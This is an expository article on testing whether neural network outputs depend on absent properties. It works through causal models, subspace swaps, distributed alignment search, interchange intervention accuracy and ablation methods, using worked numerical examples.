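# Testing causation by absence in neural networks with subspace interventions and distributed alignment search

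## Absence as a value of a variable

In causation by absence, an outcome depends on something that did not happen or was not there. Flowers die because nobody watered them, and a doctor rules out a disease because a symptom is missing. Neural networks show the same kind of dependence. A network that rates film reviews may score "the plot was good" as positive partly because the sentence contains no "not". Such cases are difficult for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations, because no part of the input corresponds to the absence.

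One way to test for causation by absence in a neural network is to change the network's internal state while it runs and watch the output. Subspace interventions change only the part of the state that lies in a chosen subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent within the space of possible states. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to change. Both methods treat an absence as one value of a variable, an idea borrowed from the theory of causation.

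### The unwatered flowers

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, work through a case in which a homeowner goes on vacation in hot, dry weather, her neighbor does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. Their model has three variables. H is 1 if the weather is hot and 0 if it is cool. W is 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers and 0 if not. D is 1 if the flowers die and 0 if they live. One equation links them:

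D = H × (1 − W)

In the story H = 1 and W = 0, so D = 1. The equation works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side sets the left side and never the reverse. Such an equation is called a *mechanism*, and a set of variables with their possible values and mechanisms is a *causal model*. An *intervention* replaces one variable's mechanism with a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Setting W to 1 gives D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the flowers live. "Had the neighbor watered them, they would have lived" is therefore a *counterfactual* that is true in this model. Intervening on D, say by spraying the flowers with weedkiller, would not change W.

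W = 0 and H = 1 play the same role in the arithmetic. Each is a value of a variable, and changing either one changes D. This is ordinary practice in causal modeling. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the values of a variable can stand for the occurrence or non-occurrence of an event. This also avoids an old puzzle set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022). If causes are events, and a failure to water a plant is not an event, it is hard to see how the failure could cause anything. Philosophers still disagree about whether omissions are causes in the full sense, but they can agree on every equation.

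The coding of the variable is a convention. If we replace W with N = 1 − W, for "the neighbor neglects the flowers", the equation becomes D = H × N. Every prediction stays the same, but 0 now stands for watering. Ordinary language doesn't settle what counts as an absence either. Halpern and Hitchcock mention an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath, which one could call an act or an absence of breathing. The *absent value* of a two-valued variable is therefore the value for which the property does not hold, whether it is coded as 0 or 1.

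A neural network is also a causal model if each neuron is treated as a variable, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) does. The variable's value is a real number, and its mechanism is the formula the network uses to compute it. An experimenter can read and set each variable exactly, which nobody can do with weather or brains. But people can't interpret this model directly, so researchers propose a *high-level causal model* with a few named variables and ask whether the network behaves like it.

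Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that is True when the two variables agree. For two triangles followed by two squares, both variables are True, so the output is True. Setting the first variable to False without changing the shapes makes the output False. This intervention writes an absence (no match) into a computation whose input contains the match. Doing the same in a trained network requires finding something in the network that has the same role as the variable.

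### Activation vectors, directions and dictionaries

While a network processes an input, it holds a list of numbers at each layer and position, called an *activation vector*. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose a layer has only two neurons, with outputs 4 and 2. We can plot this vector as the point (4, 2), with the first neuron's output on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. These axes are the *neuron basis*.

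The point (4, 2) also has a coordinate along any other line through the origin. For example, the *direction* (0.6, 0.8) is an arrow of length one, and the point's coordinate along it is the sum of the products of matching entries, 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. The point's *projection* onto the line is the closest point on the line, 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). The remainder, (1.6, −1.2), is perpendicular to the line. The two parts add up to (4, 2), so the split loses no information, and one could change the projection while keeping the remainder. The line is the simplest example of a *subspace*. In a larger activation space, a subspace can also be a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin, and it need not line up with any neuron.

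Directions that combine several neurons matter because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts. A *dictionary* is a learned set of directions, called *features*, meant to separate these concepts. It usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of features, each multiplied by a coefficient. There are typically more features than neurons, and on any one input most of the coefficients are zero.

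### Neurons that encode an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define encoded absence for a single neuron. Take an input and a concept, such as a dog's snout, that could be in it or not. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of that input, if

activation with the concept < activation without the concept.

Hesse and colleagues build a neuron that responds to a concept's absence by giving it a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, along with a source of positive drive so that there is some activation to suppress. Suppose neuron *a* detects reddish fur, neuron *b* detects the snout of a rival breed, and neuron *c* computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, *c* is 2. If the rival snout is added, so that *b* = 2, *c* falls to 0. High values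 of *c* therefore go with "reddish fur and no rival snout". The drive could also come from a constant bias term. Training can produce this wiring without anyone designing it. When Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel, its "no green" output ended up with a positive weight from a red-and-blue detector and a negative weight from a green one.

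They then looked for the effect in full-sized classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. For each channel (one detector applied across the whole image) in the last convolutional layer of VGG19, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch of the kind that activates the channel least into a random corner of each image. These patches lowered average activation from 2.98 to 0.94. Random patches lowered it only to 2.68, so damage to the image explains little of the drop. The inhibition was statistically significant relative to random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

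The definition behind those striking shares is easy to satisfy. Hesse and colleagues count any family of input patterns with a common effect on the neuron as a concept, and most neurons probably have some pattern that lowers their activation.

Changing the network's predictions is a harder test. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and pasted in eight patches that least activated the single most important channel. The predicted class changed 84% of the time, against 8% for random patches. Much of that gap is not due to absence, because a patch showing another animal is also positive evidence for that animal. When they allowed only suppression, so that no neuron's activation could rise, the rates were 8.2% and 3.5%. This second comparison is the better measure of absence, and it shows a real but modest effect from patches chosen for one channel.

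### Threshold, basis and sign

The definition compares two activations. Someone who wants to look at one activation and read off "absent" has to make further choices.

A threshold is the most obvious of them. If a neuron sits at 0.8 on sentences without a negation and at 0.3 on sentences with one, then with a threshold of 0.5 it counts as on exactly when the negation is absent. With a threshold of zero, it counts as on in both cases, so its state doesn't distinguish them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sets the threshold at zero, while *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) counts a neuron as firing only between a lower and an upper bound. Some evidence supports using bounds. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found that in the neurons most strongly tied to a set of topics, each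 topic tends to occupy its own band of activation values. But the width of a band is a multiple of the standard deviation, and the researcher chooses the multiple.

ReLU also imposes a cut-off by turning negative values into 0. If a neuron's weighted sum is −0.5 without the concept and −2 with it, the concept inhibits the neuron, but the output is 0 both times. Hesse and colleagues therefore look for inhibiting patterns before the ReLU.

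When activations are thresholded, a neuron's explanation can also include "not cat" because the neuron is off wherever there are cats, even if cats don't turn it off. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) turn activations into on-off masks and search for the formula of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT that best matches each mask. Hesse and colleagues tested such formulas by pasting in patches of the concepts they negate. In VGG19 the average activation was 2.51, nearly the same as the 2.53 with random patches in the same channels.

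The choices of basis and sign are easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose that adding a negation to a sentence moves a two-neuron activation vector from (3, 1) to (1, 3). We can apply the definition to several directions in this space. Hesse and colleagues allow this in an appendix, where they replace the neuron's activation with the coordinate along a direction.

| Direction measured | Without negation | With negation | Verdict |
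|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | encodes absence |
| Second neuron, (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | encodes presence |
| Diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | 2.8 | 2.8 | encodes neither |
| Other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71) | 1.4 | −1.4 | encodes absence |
| The same line reversed, (−0.71, 0.71) | −1.4 | 1.4 | encodes presence |

The network is in the same two states in every row. Whenever a concept shifts the activation vector, half of all directions encode the concept's absence: those at an angle of more than 90 degrees to the shift. If any direction is allowed, it is therefore unsurprising to find one that encodes the absence.

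One can reply that neurons are special directions, because a nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately. Researchers call such a set of axes a *privileged basis*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to carry the preference for the right verb form ("the parents are", "the parent is") when the rest were set to their average values. That is about as small a set as dictionary features gave. But units taken from the same blocks one step later, after a weight matrix had mixed the neurons together, required sets about 100 times larger. The case for the neuron basis therefore depends on where in the network the units are taken.

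The sign is also partly fixed. ReLU treats positive and negative values differently, so which direction counts as "up" for a ReLU neuron is not arbitrary. Hesse and colleagues concede that a network with a symmetric function such as tanh could represent a concept's presence with negative values and its absence with positive ones, and that their method would then have to be interpreted in reverse.

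The same problem arises with dictionaries. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that the usual sparse autoencoders forbid negative coefficients, so a two-sided concept has to be split into two features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two features as mutually exclusive. Zhu and colleagues trained dictionaries that allow negative coefficients and found a single feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". On a sentence about a woman, a conventional dictionary could have an inactive "man" feature and an active "woman" feature, while theirs has one active feature with a negative coefficient. An apparent absence in one dictionary can therefore be a full-strength activation in the other. Their dictionaries also reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity, which is a reason to prefer them as descriptions,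 but the network computes the same thing whichever dictionary is used to describe it.

If the claim that an output depended on an absence is to be about the network, it should survive a change of threshold, basis or sign. A promising way to test such a claim is to intervene on a subspace of the activation vector instead of reading individual units. We copy the vector's component in that subspace from an input that lacks the property into the processing of one that has it, then check whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. Copying needs no threshold, and reversing the sign of a direction doesn't change the subspace it spans, but someone still has to choose which subspace to copy.

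## How a subspace swap writes the value "absent"

Suppose for now that we already have a subspace to test. A swap needs two inputs. The *base* is the input whose processing we alter, and the *source* is the input we copy from. To write "absent", we choose a source that lacks the property. The swap then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the source and save its activation vector, h_source, at one layer and position.
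2. Run the network on the base and stop at the same layer and position, where the activation vector is h_base.
3. Remove the projection of h_base onto the subspace, and put the projection of h_source in its place.
4. Finish the run from the new vector, h′, and read the output.

This is a *subspace swap*. In symbols,

h′ = (I − P) h_base + P h_source

Here P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace and I is the identity matrix, so (I − P) h_base is the part of the base's vector perpendicular to the subspace. That part keeps whatever else the network has computed about the base.

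Take the earlier two-neuron vector (4, 2) as the base and the line along (0.6, 0.8) as the subspace, which gave the projection (2.4, 3.2) and the remainder (1.6, −1.2). If the source's vector is (5, 0), its coordinate along the line is 3 and its projection is (1.8, 2.4). The swap gives (1.6, −1.2) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.4, 1.2). For a single direction **v** of length one, there is a shorter way to get the same result, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write as

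h′ = h_base + (p_source − p_base) **v**

where p_source and p_base are the two coordinates along **v**. In the example, (4, 2) moves by (3 − 4) × (0.6, 0.8). If the two inputs have the same coordinate along **v**, the swap does nothing.

The swap depends on the subspace but not on the axes we use inside it. To see why, take k perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and make them the columns of a matrix Q. Then P = QQᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. Any other such set of axes for the same subspace has the form QO, where O is a k-by-k rotation or reflection, so that OOᵀ = I. The new projection matrix is

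(QO)(QO)ᵀ = QOOᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ = P

For a line, the only possible change is to reverse the vector, and (−**v**)(−**v**)ᵀ = **vv**ᵀ. The diagonal and its reverse, which got opposite verdicts in the earlier table, therefore give the same swap. But the formula depends on which vectors count as perpendicular, and that can change when the coordinates do.

### The same swap in the causal model

A changed output is weak evidence that the swap wrote "absent", since damage to the activation vector can also change the output. We also need to predict what the output should become, using the high-level causal model. We run the causal model on the source input and note the variable's value, then run it on the base input with the variable fixed at that value.

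Both operations are *interchange interventions*, which replace part of the base's state with the corresponding part of the source's state and then finish the computation. The part is a named variable in the causal model and a component of an activation vector in the network. Interchange interventions on networks are also called activation patching.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with addition. The causal model has a variable for carrying the one, which is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and 0 for 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the intervention writes the absence of a carry into a sum that needs one, and the causal model outputs 32. If a subspace of the network holds the carry, swapping it should also give 32. This prediction is demanding because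 32 is not the right answer to either sum.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output:

IIA = (base-source pairs on which the two outputs agree) / (all pairs tested)

To compare the outputs, we need a rule that translates the network's output into the causal model's terms, such as "a positive number means True". When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on those pairs is the network's ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*.

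### Sixteen swaps in a network that computes AND

The smallest useful test case comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced distributed alignment search. Its network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 if a property is present and 0 if it is absent. There are two hidden neurons:

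h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is True if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. Since cos 20° is about 0.94 and sin 20° about 0.34, the four possible inputs give these values:

| Input [x₁, x₂] | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

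The network therefore computes "x₁ and x₂" without error. The proposed causal model has one variable for each property, V₁ and V₂, and it outputs True when both are True. Does the first neuron hold V₁?

We copy h₁ from the source and keep the base's h₂. The causal model takes V₁ from the source and V₂ from the base, so its output should be True exactly when the source has the first property and the base has the second. Four inputs give 16 ordered base–source pairs. The table gives the value of h₁ + h₂ after each swap, first for the neuron and then for a rotated line.

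| Value written to V₁ | Base | Source | Causal model | Swap of neuron h₁ | Swap of rotated line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | False | 0.00, False | 0.00, False |
| absent | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | False | 0.94, False | 0.60, False |
| absent | [1, 0] | [0, 0] | False | 0.34, False | 0.00, False |
| absent | [1, 1] | [0, 0] | False | 1.28, False | 0.60, False |
| absent | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | False | −0.34, False | 0.00, False |
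| absent | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | False | 0.60, False | 0.60, False |
| absent | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | False | 0.00, False | 0.00, False |
| absent | [1, 1] | [0, 1] | False | 0.94, False | 0.60, False |
| present | [0, 0] | [1, 0] | False | 0.94, False | 1.28, False |
| present | [0, 1] | [1, 0] | True | 1.88, True | 1.88, True |
| present | [1, 0] | [1, 0] | False | 1.28, False | 1.28, False |
| present | [1, 1] | [1, 0] | True | 2.22, True | 1.88, True |
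| present | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | False | 0.60, False | 1.28, False |
| present | [0, 1] | [1, 1] | True | **1.54, False** | 1.88, True |
| present | [1, 0] | [1, 1] | False | 0.94, False | 1.28, False |
| present | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | True | 1.88, True | 1.88, True |

Swapping the neuron matches the causal model on 15 of 16 pairs, including all eight that write "absent". It fails when we write "present" from the source [1, 1] into the base [0, 1]. The causal model outputs True, but the network's sum reaches only 1.54.

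The swap from [1, 1] fails because the neuron mixes the two properties. The number we copy is 0.94 for the first property minus 0.34 for the second, so the swap carries over some of the second property when we meant to copy only the first. Swapping from [1, 0], the other source with the first property, works because nothing is subtracted.

Geiger and colleagues fix this by rotating the coordinates by −20°, which undoes the mixing. The first rotated coordinate, measured along the line through (0.94, 0.34), equals x₁, and the second equals x₂. In the failed case, swapping along this line moves the base's vector from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), which is the vector the network produces for [1, 1]. The neuron swap had produced (0.60, 0.94), a vector that no input gives. All 16 pairs now agree. The neuron's failure was therefore evidence only against the guess that V₁ lines up with a neuron,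 not against the causal model.

### Why the test must also restore presence

If we had tested only whether the neuron can write "absent", it would have scored perfectly, but so would many worse candidates. When h₂ is at its highest value, 1.28, the sum stays below the threshold as long as h₁ is under about 0.52. We could therefore ignore the source, set h₁ to any number below that, and still match the causal model on all eight "absent" pairs. Six of the eight are even easier to match, because the output was already False before the swap and only has to stay False.

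A swap that changes nothing would still agree with the causal model on 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%, so the neuron's 94% is less impressive than it sounds. A correct swap changes the output only on the other four pairs, where the second property is present in the base and the first differs between base and source. The swap writes "absent" in two of these pairs and "present" in the other two, and the neuron fails on one of the "present" pairs.

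An AND fails when any one of its inputs is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain what this means for patching. For C = A AND B, copying a bad value of A into a good run breaks the output, but copying a good value of A into a bad run doesn't repair it, since B is still bad. For C = A OR B, the good value restores the output in a bad run, but the bad value doesn't break it in a good run. They conclude that copying bad values into a good run tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behavior, that copying good values into a bad run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, and that neither result implies the other.

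Which direction is easy depends on the role of the absence. In the AND network, the absence of a property switches the output off. In the example of the unwatered flowers, the absence of watering helps to switch the output on, so writing "watering" is the easy direction. Writing "no watering" into a hot, watered case has to produce a death, which a swap that merely does damage is unlikely to do. A test of causation by absence should therefore write "absent" where the property was present and also write "present" where it was absent.

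In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into their definition of interchange-consistent inputs. The network must match the causal model both when they copy from the first input into the second and when they copy from the second into the first. The neuron fails this test on the pair [0, 1] and [1, 1] because only one direction works.

They also object to summarizing everything in one IIA score, and give a good example of what it can hide. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C", and looked for a subspace that holds the final answer. One candidate had an IIA of about 0.78, which is hard to interpret by itself. When they grouped inputs whose values could be swapped successfully with one another, one group consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" is false. The answer on those inputs is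 simply C, so swaps among them can't distinguish a subspace that holds only C from one that holds the whole answer. The score averaged the results from a group of inputs where the hypothesis worked with comparisons where it didn't.

### Distributed alignment search

We could work out the right line in the AND network from its weights, but in a trained network nobody knows it in advance. Earlier methods tried one group of neurons after another, which misses any variable that doesn't line up with neurons and quickly becomes impractical. Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years; their own method took 502 seconds.

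DAS replaces the trial and error with gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks. It goes as follows:

1. Write down a high-level causal model and choose the variable to look for.
2. Choose a layer and position in the network, and a subspace size k.
3. Sample many base-source pairs. For each, carry out the interchange intervention in the causal model and record its output as the *counterfactual label*.
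4. Start with a random rotation matrix R, which rewrites activation vectors in new coordinates. The first k of these coordinates are the candidate subspace.
5. For each pair, swap those k coordinates in the network, rotate back, finish the run and compare the output with the label.
6. Adjust R to reduce the mismatch. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the mismatch stops falling.
7. Measure IIA on new pairs.

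DAS changes only R. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed, so DAS searches the network's existing computation for a place where a swap has the predicted effect, and doesn't train the network to compute anything new.

The counterfactual label is often the wrong answer for the base input. For the base [0, 1] and the source [1, 1] in the AND network, the correct answer is False, but the counterfactual label is True. Since the network was never trained to produce such outputs, its accuracy on the task doesn't guarantee a high IIA.

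The measure of mismatch is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −log p(label)

where p(label) is the probability that the network gives the counterfactual label after the swap. If the probability is 1, the loss is 0, and as the probability approaches 0 the loss grows without limit. IIA itself wouldn't work as a training signal, because it only changes when an output flips from wrong to right or back. The loss responds to small turns of the subspace, and gradient descent can follow it through the network's later layers to R.

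In the earlier formula, P = RᵀER, where E keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero. R must be orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. Geiger and colleagues impose this so that the search rotates the activation vector without stretching it. They mention that the map could also be non-linear, which is much more permissive and changes what a high IIA can be taken to show. *Causal Abstraction* treats the rotation as a change of variables. The network computes what it did before, but in coordinates where each high-level variable can have its own block.

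DAS can look for several variables at once by giving each its own block of coordinates and, if needed, its own source input. A swap could then take V₁ from one input, V₂ from another, and everything else from the base input.

A full rotation matrix R has far more numbers than a small subspace needs. For an activation vector with 512 entries, R has about 262,000 numbers, while a two-dimensional subspace needs only 512 × 2 = 1,024. Recent work often learns only the smaller matrix. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a matrix with k columns, the Q of the earlier formula.

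With only two neurons, the search is over a single angle. An angle of 0° corresponds to neuron h₁, which gives 15 agreements out of 16, and 20° is the line that Geiger and colleagues chose. Repeating the arithmetic for other lines gives 16 out of 16 anywhere between roughly 14° and 23°, because the output depends only on which side of 1.8 the sum falls. Even a perfect IIA over every possible input therefore doesn't identify a unique subspace. At 20° the swapped vector is always one that the network produces for some input, but this doesn't raise IIA.

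### Choosing the size and checking the result

Standard distributed alignment search (DAS) requires choosing k, the number of dimensions in the subspace, in advance. If k is too small, the subspace may miss part of the variable. If k is too large, the swap can also carry over other information about the source. When k equals the length of the activation vector, the swap replaces everything at that position. Trying every size for a vector with 1,024 entries would in principle take 1,024 runs of DAS.

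*Boundless DAS*, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight m between 0 and 1 and mixes the two inputs accordingly:

new coordinate = (1 − m) × base coordinate + m × source coordinate

A learned boundary determines which coordinates get weights near 1. At first the boundary is blurred, so gradient descent can shift it a little at a time. Training gradually sharpens it until nearly every weight is close to 0 or 1. For evaluation, Wu and colleagues round the weights, which gives an ordinary subspace swap. They used the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, where the rotation matrix alone had 16.8 million parameters. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the subspace size in a similar way.

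DAS has so many adjustable parameters that it can fit accidental features of its training pairs, so IIA should be measured on pairs it has not seen. *Finding Alignments* tracked IIA on both training and unseen pairs but reported the training figures in its main tables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines IIA as a score on new intervention data. The MIB benchmark has separate sets for training, tuning and testing, and withholds one test set from the people who submit results. In one task, the hidden set contains names and objects that never occur in the public training and test sets.

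Separate tuning data matters because a DAS experiment usually involves many runs. Mueller and colleagues search over every layer and several hand-picked token positions, and report both the best layer and the average over layers. Geiger and colleagues run each search from three random starting points and keep the best. The best of many runs will look slightly better than it is unless one checks it on data that wasn't used to select it.

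The score also has to be compared with a baseline, as the idle swap showed. Wu and colleagues get theirs by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. This baseline was about 0.50 for some of the causal models they tested and 0.60 for others, depending on how often the intervention should change the answer. An IIA of 0.70 is therefore better evidence for a hypothesis with a baseline of 0.50 than for one with a baseline of 0.60.

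### What the investigator still supplies

Gradient descent finds the subspace, but a person has to set up the problem, and the most important choice is the causal model. DAS can't search for a variable such as "negation absent" unless someone includes it in that model. Several causal models can also solve the same task perfectly. Comparing their IIA scores shows which one fits the network best, but even that model may be wrong.

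The investigator also needs inputs for which the variable's value is known, and a way to make pairs that differ in that value. This is simple for arithmetic or artificial logic tasks but harder for natural text, where removing a negation may also change a sentence's length, emphasis or topic. Mueller and colleagues discard pairs if the network answers the base or the source incorrectly, because a failed swap would otherwise be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake.

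The mix of pairs matters especially for absences, because most properties are absent from most inputs. Suppose each property in the AND network were present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The one pair on which neuron h₁ fails would make up 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09% of random draws. The neuron's IIA would be 99.91%, and a test on a few hundred random pairs would probably miss the problem. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases, and they choose their pairs so that different variables predict different outputs. A test of absence would ideally use equal numbers of pairs that write "absent" and "present", with enough of each in which the output should change.

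A low score may mean that the causal model is wrong, that the investigator picked the wrong layer or too small a subspace, or that the network encodes the variable in a way that no flat subspace captures. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that in practice researchers take a successful search as sufficient evidence for the causal model. Wu and colleagues state that a failed search is weaker evidence and doesn't prove that the structure is missing.

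Finally, the experimenter has to choose which source inputs stand for "absent", and different sources may supply different values. In the AND network, [0, 0] and [0, 1] both lack the first property, but neuron h₁ is 0 for [0, 0] and −0.34 for [0, 1]. Both inputs give exactly 0 on the rotated line, but only because Geiger and colleagues built the network that way.

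## Which activations count as absent

An experimenter can avoid choosing source inputs by overwriting the subspace with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. This is called *ablation*, and researchers use it mainly to find out how much a network depends on one of its parts. Ablation doesn't necessarily make a property absent, because the later layers still receive some value. That value may have the same effect as "absent" or "present", or it may be unlike any those layers have received before. Images raise the same problem. Hesse and colleagues mention earlier work on pictures of digits that equated absence with black pixels, which fails for photographs, where a black pixel can be meaningful.

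Researchers commonly use the following methods:

| Method | Value written to the subspace | What fixes the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 in every coordinate | the origin of the coordinates |
| Mean ablation | the average activation over a reference set of inputs | the choice of reference set |
| Resampling | the activation from an input drawn at random | the set and the luck of the draw |
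| Optimal ablation | the constant that disturbs the network's outputs least | the measure of disturbance and the inputs it is averaged over |
| Copying from a source without the property | that source's activation | the source, and the causal model that labels it |

The subspace swap copies activations from a source input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use "resample ablation" for copying from any other input, while Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reserve the term for inputs drawn independently of the current one. "Resampling" has the narrower sense here.

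### Zero ablation depends on the origin

Zero ablation of a subspace keeps (I − P)h, the part of the activation vector outside the subspace, and discards the rest. *Amnesic probing* does this to a direction that a trained classifier can use to predict a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this method alongside a version that copies the component along that direction from another input. Erasing information about a property is different from setting the activation to a value that represents the property's absence. For example, the neuron that Hesse and colleagues constructed falls to 0 when a rival breed's snout appears. Setting it to 0 in a picture of reddish fur alone therefore gives it the value it has when the snout is present.

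The value 0 also depends on where we put the origin. Suppose we rewrite a network so that it adds the same vector **c** to the activation vector on every input and subtracts **c** again before the next layer. The rewritten network gives the same outputs as the old one. In a subspace swap, the base and the source both carry the extra **c**, so the swapped vector is

(I − P)(h_base + **c**) + P(h_source + **c**) = h′ + **c**

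The subtraction leaves h′, and the output is the same as before. For zero ablation, the vector is

(I − P)(h_base + **c**) = (I − P)h_base + **c** − P**c**

and the subtraction leaves (I − P)h_base − P**c**. In terms of the old coordinates, zero ablation now writes −P**c** where it used to write 0. By choosing **c**, we can make it write any value we like.

The AND network makes this concrete. In the rotated coordinates, where y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, it answers True when

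1.282y₁ + 0.598y₂ − 1.8 > 0

Now let the network store z₁ = y₁ − 1 in place of y₁, and change the bias to compensate:

1.282z₁ + 0.598y₂ − 0.518 > 0

The value for "present" has changed from 1 to 0, and the value for "absent" from 0 to −1. The table gives the left-hand side of these inequalities for each input, without ablation and after zeroing the first coordinate in each version.

| Input [x₁, x₂] | No ablation | y₁ set to 0 | z₁ set to 0 |
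|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | −1.80, False | −1.80, False | −0.52, False |
| [0, 1] | −1.20, False | −1.20, False | **0.08, True** |
| [1, 0] | −0.52, False | −1.80, False | −0.52, False |
| [1, 1] | 0.08, True | **−1.20, False** | 0.08, True |

The two versions agree on every input, but zeroing affects them differently. Zeroing y₁ sets it to the value for "absent" and makes the answer for [1, 1] False, while zeroing z₁ sets it to the value for "present" and makes the answer for [0, 1] True. A swap from [0, 1] into [1, 1] gives −1.20 in both versions.

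Zero could still be a sensible choice if trained networks used it as a resting state. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes that neurons have a default activation, typically zero, when the input contains nothing they respond to, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) holds that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. The case for zero is better for dictionary features, because most of them are off on any one input. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that mean ablation shifts the score under study wherever a feature does not fire, because it replaces the feature's 0 with an average value. But this resting state is a property of the dictionary rather than the network, as the signed feature for "man" and "woman" showed.

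### Mean ablation depends on the reference set

Mean ablation avoids this dependence on the origin, because shifting every activation by **c** also shifts their mean by **c**. Its result depends instead on which inputs go into the average.

On the input [1, 1], the AND network outputs True as long as y₁ is above about 0.938. Since y₁ is 1 for inputs with the first property and 0 for inputs without it, its mean is the share of inputs in the reference set that have the property. If 80% have it, mean ablation sets y₁ to 0.8, a value no input produces, and the output becomes False. If 95% have it, mean ablation sets y₁ to 0.95, which no input produces either, but the network still outputs True, so an experimenter might conclude that the output doesn't depend on the property.

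Miller and colleagues explain that mean ablation and resampling delete the information that varies across the reference set and preserve whatever is constant across it. A property that nearly every reference input has will therefore mostly survive. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) decomposes an activation into a reference mean plus a deviation. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both.

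These choices affect published results. Miller and colleagues re-tested several circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that researchers consider responsible for a task, and found that the circuits' scores changed considerably with seemingly minor details of the ablation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses interchange interventions and zero ablation to compare methods for finding the parts of a language model that matter. Some gradient-based methods did well with interchange interventions but much worse with zero ablation.

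One remedy is to build the reference set only from inputs that lack the property. In the AND network's rotated coordinates, the mean is then exactly 0, the absent value. But if the absent activations differ, their mean may match none of them. Neuron h₁ has two absent values, 0 and −0.34, so this remedy would set it to −0.17, which the neuron never produces.

### Resampling and the least harmful constant

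Resampling writes only values that some input produces, but it picks them at random. If 80% of the inputs have the first property, it writes "present" 80% of the time. On [1, 1], it therefore changes the answer only 20% of the time, even though the network can't answer True there without the property.

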